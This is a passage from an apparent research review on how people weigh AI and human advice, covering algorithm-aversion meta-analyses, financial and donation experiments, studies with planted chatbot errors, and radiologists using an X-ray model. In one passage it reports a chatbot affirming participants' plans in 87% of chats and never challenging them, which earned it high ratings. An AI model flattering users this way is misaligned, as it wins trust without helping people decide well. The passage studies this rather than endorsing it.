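Emotion made very little difference once the analysis included how capable AI seemed. Where AI seemed capable, the average d was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. Where AI seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50, both favoring humans. People slightly preferred humans even on impersonal tasks that called for a lot of reasoning (−0.20).

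The older explanation seems to combine two separate things, whether a question has a right answer and whether the answer is about the person who gets it. A film recommendation is a matter of taste and is also about the person. A skin cancer diagnosis is a matter of fact but is still about the person, and people leaned towards a human for it. They leaned towards the algorithm for a pop song's chart position, which depends on the taste of millions of other people and can be checked the following week. Whether the answer is about them therefore seems to matter more than whether the question is one of fact or taste.

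Matchmaking is harder to fit into Qin and colleagues' account. Predicting whether Julia will find a particular man funny depends on her individual taste, so the task seems highly personal, yet people gave the algorithm's advice more weight than advice from 48 other people. They may not have thought the algorithm more capable at this task, either. If they didn't, the account fails here on both conditions.

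The personalization explanation could still hold if personalization matters mainly to the person on the receiving end, since the participants weren't looking for a date themselves. MIT Sloan makes a similar point about hiring: a recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal chore that AI does well, while applicants consider the same process very personal. If the need for personalization depends on a person's role, one rating per setting can't fully capture it, and an experiment in which people play a recruiter may get different results from one in which they play an applicant.

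### What an average of all tasks means

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. On average, people mildly preferred humans (d = −0.21).

This average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. In the first version of the analysis by Qin and colleagues, 52 of 150 samples involved tasks that met both of their conditions. Weighting the four groups by their number of samples gives an overall d of about −0.26, close to the figure from Zehnle and colleagues. If two thirds of the samples had involved such tasks, the same calculation would give almost zero, even if people's attitudes to AI were unchanged.

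Zehnle and colleagues also found large differences between settings, with more negative responses in transport and public safety than in areas where AI improves productivity, such as business and management. Responses also varied with what researchers called the machine. They were most negative for AI with a body, such as a robot, and less negative for AI assistants or plain algorithms. A study of a robot in a hospital and a study of an algorithm in a sales office therefore differ in at least the setting and the type of machine, so any difference in their results can't be attributed to the task alone.

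Aversion has also shrunk over time. The change was clearest in people's views of the machine's performance or competence, and in the most recent years the aversion was close to zero. This fits the capability condition quite well. As people come to think that AI can do more, impersonal tasks should move from the bottom row of the table to the top, and people should start to prefer machines for them. Personal tasks should change less, because being good at a task meets only one of the two conditions. The average trend doesn't test this prediction, because a test would need to follow the same personal and impersonal tasks over several years. Zehnle and colleagues keep their dataset open to new effect sizes, so someone could eventually use it for such a test.

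Finally, the effects were smaller in more realistic studies. People asked to imagine an AI doctor probably report their general attitude to AI doctors, whereas people given actual advice can judge the advice itself. If so, part of the aversion in older research came from the method, and studies of what people do should find less aversion than studies of what they say.

### Preferring one adviser and following another

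Several investment experiments measured both which adviser people said they preferred and how they responded to its advice. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2023) describes two such experiments, with 138 and 578 people, run with Andreas Kappes at City, University of London. Participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played an investment game for real rewards, revising their choice after advice from an AI or a human in each of 32 rounds, or 26 in the second experiment.

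The average preference in the first experiment was 57, slightly on the human side. The average weight of advice was 0.43, and it didn't differ between AI and human advisers. The second experiment replicated these results. Musso (2024), reporting on the same total of 716 people, adds that those with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. So preferences had some effect, but most people's were too mild to matter much. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted the weight they gave it better than their preference did. This makes sense because a preference is a comparison between two advisers, while participants in the game had only one and had to decide whether that one was worth listening to.

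*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people in which participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. They apparently didn't expect to like the AI's advice as much as they did.

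In other financial studies, people trusted or followed advice more when a human was involved. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that investors believed human analysts most, then a combination of human and AI, and AI alone least. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI and a banker together. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved because they felt more comfortable with the decision. The bankers didn't necessarily make the advice worse. All these studies are about money, so the type of task can't explain why their results differ. The reason may be that bank customers have more at stake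 than people playing an online game, and that a banker is more reassuring than a stranger.

A donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separates ratings from behaviour in another way. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

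People rated the chatbot as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

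These ratings were a response to the conversations, not to a label. The chatbot wrote 525 words per conversation on average and the humans 65, and the chatbot much more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. It also affirmed what people were planning in 87% of chats, against 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. Affirming a plan may well earn an adviser a high rating without changing the plan. When the advisers did suggest an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to donate different amounts. Equal donations therefore don't show that people gave both advisers equal weight.

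Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully who they would be talking to, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed it. The donation result and nearly all of the ratings held among those who believed it. Other online studies that compare human and machine advisers may be a poor measure of how people respond to humans if a third of the participants suspect that the "human" is a machine.

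The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes bystanders, who judge advice without having to act on it, from deciders, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated human and AI advice about equally, but deciders generally preferred advice from humans. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the human's.

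| Evidence | What people said or chose | What people did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Musso | Slightly preferred humans | Gave both the same weight |
| *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* | Mostly chose the human | Followed the AI more |
| Maier and colleagues | Rated the AI higher | Donated about the same |
| American Marketing Association | Rated both the same | Accepted human advice more |

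Behaviour differs from stated views in every row, but not in a consistent direction, so no simple correction to survey results would predict what people will do. The meta-analysis partly explains this. The preference for humans among deciders was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. A judgment about a stranger's weight or Julia's love life is very distant, while a decision about a health plan is close. This distinction is very similar to the personalization condition, and it would also explain why bank customers liked having a banker involved.

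Some studies also ask people to hand over the decision itself. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes delegating to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for better outcomes. Someone who refuses to delegate may still be happy to take the algorithm's advice, because they keep the final say.

### Comparing the weights with the machine's accuracy

Few of these studies compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight it deserved, but the experiments by Logg and colleagues allow a rough check. If a participant is about as good at the task as the earlier participants whose answers were combined into the advice, the best final answer is the average of everyone's guesses, including the participant's own. Advice from n people should therefore get a weight of n/(n + 1), which is 0.98 for the 48 people behind the matchmaking advice and more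 than 0.99 for the 275 behind the song forecasts. A mistake that everybody makes doesn't change this weight, because the participant makes it too.

For the songs, people gave the advice a weight of 0.37 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.21 when it was labeled as coming from people. Both weights are far too low, and the difference of 0.16 is small compared with the shortfall of more than 0.6 that remained under the algorithm label.

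Participants with the human label did worse despite having better information. They knew that the forecast combined the answers of 275 people, which is a good reason to trust it. The others read only that an algorithm had produced the estimate, not how it worked or how accurate it was, so they had more reason to be cautious, yet they gave it more weight. The algorithm label helped here because the advice was good, but a poor algorithm with the same label might have received the same extra weight.

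The matchmaking advice could be checked only in theory, because Julia is fictional and nobody can find out whether she would have enjoyed the dinner. In the donation experiment, the advice has no correct weight, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. In the investment game, giving AI and human advice equal weight would be right only if both were equally useful. If one adviser were much better, equal weighting would be a costly mistake, even though it would count as a good result in a study of aversion.

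The meta-analyses have the same gap. A d of −0.36 for personal tasks where AI seems capable could mean that patients are turning down a better diagnosis, or that they would rather talk to a doctor when both diagnoses are equally good. An experiment can tell these apart only if its task has a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one strictly better than the other. The chatbot moved people further than paid human advisers did, whether towards the better fund or the worse one.

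## Do people lean on machines too much when questions are hard?

People have reason to lean on a machine when a question is hard, but the question may be hard for the machine too. Relying more on its advice makes sense only if the machine's accuracy falls less than people's as questions get harder.

For estimates, the proportional loss of accuracy matters, because the weight that advice deserves depends on the ratio of the two typical errors, not on their size. When the shop manager typically missed by 20 units and the program by 10, with unrelated errors, the program's advice deserved a weight of 0.8. Suppose she now has to forecast sales of a product the shop has never sold, and her typical error doubles to 40.

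| Program's typical error on the new product | Deserved weight |
|---|---|
| 10 (same as before) | 0.94 |
| 20 (twice as large) | 0.80 |
| 40 (four times as large) | 0.50 |
| 80 (eight times as large) | 0.20 |

The new product is equally hard for her in every row. If the program's error also doubles, she should give its advice the same weight as before, however unsure she feels. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two answers. The simple rule was to switch when the machine's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. For a hard question, the rule has to use the machine's accuracy on similar questions, which may be far below its average.

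### Are the same questions hard for both?

Questions that are hard for people are often not hard for language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares how hard questions are for models with human measures of difficulty, such as experts' ratings. The correlations were weak on one set of questions and mostly absent or negative on another. This is an argument for leaning on the machine when questions are hard. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, a model would do equally well on questions that people find easy and hard, while people's own accuracy would fall on the hard ones.

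*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. One of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong. Smaller models did worse on the puzzles that people found hard. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were right, but only 18% of those where all three were wrong.

Results on French trivia are less encouraging. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. On their six weakest topics, the models stayed close to chance even on beginner questions, and a group of five French speakers beat them. Someone who asked a model for help only with the expert questions on those topics would probably get little.

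Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared the majority answer of a few lay people with the answer of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five of their question sets show the range:

| Questions | People right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83% | 82% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44% | 68% |
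| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 30% | 62% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 13% | 19% |

The model's lead over people grows as people's accuracy falls, then nearly disappears on the last set, where both usually fail. The sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so difficulty alone may not explain the pattern. Still, it suggests that relying more on the model is a good policy as questions get harder, until they are so hard that the model usually fails too, when it may be better to answer "I don't know".

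### Hard questions make people doubt themselves

The early experiments on difficulty used simpler machines. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three judge-adviser experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants guessed the number of people in each of ten photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Five were hard, and the five easier ones were enlarged quarters of those. The advice was labeled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

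People gave advice more weight on hard photographs, whether it was labelled as coming from a crowd or an algorithm. In the first experiment, difficulty raised the weight of crowd advice by about 0.13 and the weight of algorithm advice by about 0.17. The difference between these increases was 0.036 in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third. The extra increase for algorithms was therefore consistent but small, and most of the effect of difficulty also occurred with advice from people.

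Earlier studies disagreed about how difficulty affects people's use of algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that it made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, while Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that their own study varied difficulty more strongly and measured it more precisely than the earlier ones.

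In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true count, so the right weight to give it was 1 on every photograph. Participants' own guesses were worse on the hard photographs and the advice wasn't, so they were right to lean on it more there. But they had no way of knowing that the advice was always correct. A real program for counting crowds might well do worse with 5,000 faces than with 15, and people would presumably have leaned on it just as much.

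In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Overall, people gave accurate advice 0.11 more weight than inflated advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The gap also depended on difficulty (an interaction of −0.146). Bogert and colleagues don't state the direction, but by their coding the minus sign means that the gap disappeared on hard photographs. If that reading is right, people noticed when advice doubled the size of a crowd of 20 but not a crowd of 2,000, and they relied more on advice about hard photographs even though they were worse at judging it.

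Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, offer an explanation for the extra weight people give advice on hard questions. They asked 94 people to estimate the number of coins in a glass from photographs, which were clear for one group and blurred for the other. The advice came from an unnamed "adviser", not a machine. People with blurred photographs gave the advice a weight of 0.45, against 0.36 for people with clear ones. They were also less confident in their own estimates (3.0 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), but the two groups trusted the advice equally (3.4 in both). In Wang and Du's analysis, difficulty raised the weight by lowering self-confidence, not by changing trust, although the evidence for the effect through self-confidence was only just statistically significant.

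This is only half of the right calculation, because people can infer from self-doubt that their own error has grown, but not whether the adviser's has. An adviser looking at the same blurred photographs would also have done worse, and a careful participant would have considered that possibility.

People may also give little weight to where a machine's errors fall. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants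 who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents), even though the two patterns of error call for using the tool quite differently.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on puzzles that are hard because a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

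The three experiments, with an extra online sample, included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Each person worked on seven puzzles. Those with an assistant could open a chat with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to the puzzle, use it as much as they liked, and answer as they pleased. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

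In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who had the assistant got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, though half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and less common among those who scored higher on a short intelligence test.

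When people opened the chat and got wrong advice, they gave the assistant's answer 79.8% of the time, but this figure overstates the harm. Many people would have given the same wrong answer unaided, and Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points averaged over all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 53% of them. Assuming that an unopened chat has no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points where people opened it. So of the roughly 80 times in a hundred that they gave the assistant's wrong answer, they would otherwise have been right only about 27 times.

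Doing worse than people working alone doesn't prove bad judgment either. Anyone who follows even an excellent adviser will do badly when the adviser is wrong. Nave accepts part of this in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), where he says that it makes sense to surrender to AI when it is right. But people have to decide whether to follow the AI before they know whether it is right.

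These puzzles may be hard to solve, but an answer takes only seconds to check, which does count against the participants. Someone who hears that the ball costs 10 cents can work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Yet people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer gave it anyway in four cases out of five.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They didn't lean on the assistant more, although they had reason to, because the time limit made the puzzles harder for them but not for the machine. Accuracy without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, yet people opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of the time, against 53.9%). Once they had opened it, they followed wrong advice about as often as without the limit, and right advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%). Some of them may have run out of time, which counted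 as a wrong answer.

Under time pressure, people who opened the assistant's chat at least twice scored 71.3% when its advice was right, far better than people who worked alone without time pressure. When the advice was wrong, they scored 12.1%.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). So they got better at telling good advice from bad instead of just becoming more suspicious. Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting to be right from the effect of finding out that the assistant was unreliable.

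| Group in the third experiment | Alone | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every column. But wrong advice still left people well below the accuracy they could reach alone, by 19 points in the paid group and 12 in the other. The paid group knew more of the answers, so wrong advice had more right answers to change. The figures for people alone come from a single puzzle per person, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

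### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people could also decline to answer. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely remember such details, and little text online describes them, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. The first experiment used it live, and the others showed answers it had given earlier.

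In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Participants had to ask for the advice, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
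| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With the advice, participants in every version almost never answered "I don't know." Among unpaid participants, the advice also cut right answers by about two thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%. They must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed, because using the assistant only to fill gaps in their memory would have added wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. Average confidence, measured only in experiment 2, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

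Payment helped a little. People with access to AI asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), and their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points in each experiment but was still poor. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. By a rough calculation from experiment 3, the average paid participant without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and the average paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents.

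Following the advice may have been sensible even though it was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but by Hullman and colleagues' standard, that depends on what the participants knew. Nobody had told them that the assistant was bad at film details, and someone whose own chatbot usually gets trivia right could reasonably have expected the assistant to know the colour of a turtle. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

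In the experiments, people relied almost completely on the machine even when hard questions reduced its accuracy more than theirs. People working alone got more than a quarter of the answers right, while the machine got almost none. Its advice was fluent and specific, so nothing in it warned people that it might be wrong. Their only other evidence was a vague memory of the film, which they seem to have ignored.

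### Are planted errors a fair test?

An obvious objection to both chatbot studies is that real assistants are wrong much less often. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers half of the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) gives results from 2023 on 150 puzzles with tempting wrong answers, on which people scored 38% and ChatGPT-4 scored 96%. If Shaw and Nave's assistant had been wrong 4% of the time, and people had otherwise behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would have got about 69% right. That is 24 points more than people working alone, but copying every answer would have given them 96%. Most of the shortfall would come from not opening the chat. The same behaviour looks like surrender when half the advice is wrong, but more like under-reliance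 at a realistic error rate.

Planting errors is defensible because rare mistakes are hard to study any other way. If an assistant is wrong 4% of the time, an experimenter needs 25 trials on average to see one wrong answer. The main question is also what people do when the advice is wrong, which doesn't depend directly on how often that happens. The error rate would matter if people noticed it and adjusted, but participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback, so they had little chance to. Over weeks of use with an assistant that is nearly always right, people might check even less.

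The kind of error is a more serious problem than the number of errors. Models make real errors where they are weak, but a planted error can fall on any puzzle, including ones that no current model would miss, and comes with an explanation written to sound confident.

Xu and colleagues studied real errors on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's own 37.7%. When the model's first answer was right, the help raised accuracy by 17.4 points. When the first answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as over-reliance, because people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right. People did miss correct answers this way, but wrong advice didn't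 leave them worse off, unlike in the puzzle experiments. The second suggestion may explain part of the difference, since it could lead people to the right answer when the first was wrong. People also got most of these questions wrong without help, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from AI systems, reports even lower rates. Wrong advice misled teams that started with the right answer only 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take right advice. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so such agreement may not be rare.

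The planted-error studies are therefore good evidence that people often miss a confident wrong answer, even one they could easily check. But they provide little evidence that people rely on assistants too much overall, because that depends on how often real advice is wrong and on which questions it is wrong.

### How often would the assistant have to be wrong?

Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough answer for their own puzzles. Right advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by nearly 15. The assistant does more harm than good once the losses outweigh the gains, and the error rate at which they balance is

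break-even error rate = gain / (gain + loss) = 25.2 / (25.2 + 14.3) = 64%

On average, people got about 51% of the puzzles right with the assistant and 46% without it, even though the assistant was wrong half of the time.

It would be a mistake to apply the 64% elsewhere. It changes even within Shaw and Nave's third experiment:

| Group | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
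|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 26.1 points | 11.7 points | 69% |
| Payment and feedback | 16.8 points | 18.7 points | 47% |

The paid group was better at the puzzles, so they had less to gain from right advice and more to lose from wrong advice. Someone who copied every answer would break even if the machine was wrong as often as they were on their own. That error rate is 54% for people who get 46% of the puzzles right, and 10% for a professional who is right 90% of the time. If that professional copied an assistant that was wrong on one case in five, their accuracy would fall to 80%.

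The break-even rate also depends on which questions the machine gets wrong. The planted errors were answers that many people would have given anyway, so they did not lower those people's accuracy. Each mistake would lower accuracy more if the machine mostly erred on questions that people usually get right. The calculation also counts every wrong answer equally, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for drug doses, where one error can outweigh many small improvements.

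## Do experts weigh machine advice better than novices?

Advice deserves less weight when a person's own answers are better, so experts should usually give a machine's advice less weight than novices do. But experts can also discount the advice more than their skill justifies.

The last of the 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals showed less of a preference for the algorithm and relied on its advice less than lay people did, which made their answers less accurate. They therefore seem to have discounted the advice more than their own skill warranted.

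### Radiologists and a machine that beats most of them

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read cases drawn from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray, either alone or with a machine's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the doctor's notes and lab results), or both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of them read the same patients' cases with and without the machine's predictions, so the researchers could see how the advice changed each person's opinion.

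Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how closely the answers matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The machine was CheXpert, an image model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image, and the researchers told the radiologists so. They also described how well the model had done in earlier tests and showed the radiologists fifty examples of its output. The experiment isn't new either, since a first version of the paper came out in 2023.

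On a scale of discrimination where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the machine scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of machine and radiologist would have scored 0.88. When the radiologists saw the machine's advice, the gap between their probabilities and the machine's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%, so they had useful private information and made some use of it.

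The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the machine gave an abnormality a very low probability, and hurt when it gave a middling one. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. A perfect reasoner never does worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have combined the machine's reading with their own badly. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

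### Two mistakes with the odds

Agarwal and colleagues tested several models of how the radiologists revised their opinions. In the model that fit best, radiologists gave the machine's reading too little weight and mistakenly treated it as independent of their own, an error similar to the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the machine then gives a high reading. Among patients who look like this one to her, such a reading is 16 times as likely in those with pneumonia as in those without it. She should multiply her odds by 16, which makes them 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

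In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the machine's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 would be correct for both. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so they aren't comparable with the weight of advice. At a weight of about a quarter, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 only doubles them. A radiologist who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and gives her own opinion full weight would therefore end up at 1 to 2, or 33%.

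Underweighting wastes good advice, but it can't by itself make the advice harmful. The radiologist adjusted her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Suppose she recommends treatment above some threshold, such as 30%. If the advice raises her estimate above that threshold, the correct estimate of 80% is above it too. So whenever the advice changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change.

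A radiologist who treats the machine's reading as independent of hers can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. She sees a worrying shadow and thinks the chance is 50%, while the machine's estimate is 25%. Because 25% is well above the 10% average, the machine's reading on its own raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a multiplier of three. If she applies that multiplier to her even odds, she gets 3:1, or 75%.

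But the machine's reading is based on the same shadow. When an X-ray looks this suspicious to her and the patient does have pneumonia, the machine usually gives a much higher number, so a reading of 25% is evidence against pneumonia. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, a reading this low is three times as likely in those without pneumonia as in those with it. Her odds should then fall from even to 1 to 3, or 25%, but she has raised her estimate instead. Underweighting the machine's advice reduces the error without correcting its direction, since at a quarter of the weight she still rises to 57%.

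The real radiologists did much the same. When the machine gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how treating the machine as independent should affect them. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, with the verdict coded as 0 or 1. This error averaged about 0.22 across the experiment.

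| Expected effect of treating the machine as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error with advice | Estimated change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. A perfect reasoner would have cut the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third. This reduction is less certain than the actual changes because it depends on a statistical estimate of what the radiologists knew.

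It isn't clear how much of this is the radiologists' fault. They knew that the machine read the same X-ray, but nobody told them how often it noticed the same things they did, and they needed to know that to work out the right correction. Agarwal and colleagues don't settle whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the machine.

### Who should read which X-ray?

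If radiologists gain so little from advice, a hospital could instead divide the cases between them and the machine. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The machine reads every X-ray first. Depending on its prediction, the case is then left to the machine or goes to a radiologist, who may or may not be shown the prediction.

A radiologist costs about $10 per patient and the machine is free, so the best way to divide cases between them depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the machine should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the machine's prediction. The most accurate division would reduce costly errors and save $4.90 of the radiologist's time per patient, compared with having an unaided radiologist read every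 case.

When the machine rated an abnormality as very unlikely, its advice made the radiologists more accurate, but the machine alone was more accurate still. When its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better without the advice. If radiologists were perfect reasoners and a miss cost $10,000, the best policy would be to let the machine decide 21% of cases alone and give the radiologists its advice on the rest.

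The shares would probably be different today, because a stronger model than CheXpert should beat more than 78% of radiologists and so should be assigned more of the cases. But a better model wouldn't stop people from treating its reading as independent. The calculation also covers one abnormality at a time and assumes radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. They might read them differently if they knew the machine had kept the easy ones.

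Hospitals that give radiologists machine advice can't count on them all to use it the same way. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the program flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Some may have had harder scans, but it seems unlikely that such different acceptance rates were all close to right.

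### Does experience protect people from wrong advice?

An expert might discount good advice too much and still be better at catching bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

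| Experience | Right ratings with right suggestions | Right ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still gave a wrong rating in more than half of those cases. They also did at least as well as inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was right, so they were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just ignoring the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

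Experience in a job doesn't always bring this advantage. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a management job. They ran the same experiment with 370 students and then with people who work in human resources. Participants had up to 45 seconds per CV, and the advice was right for 75% of the CVs. Some participants read that the advice came from AI software and others that it came from a colleague. The table combines both groups.

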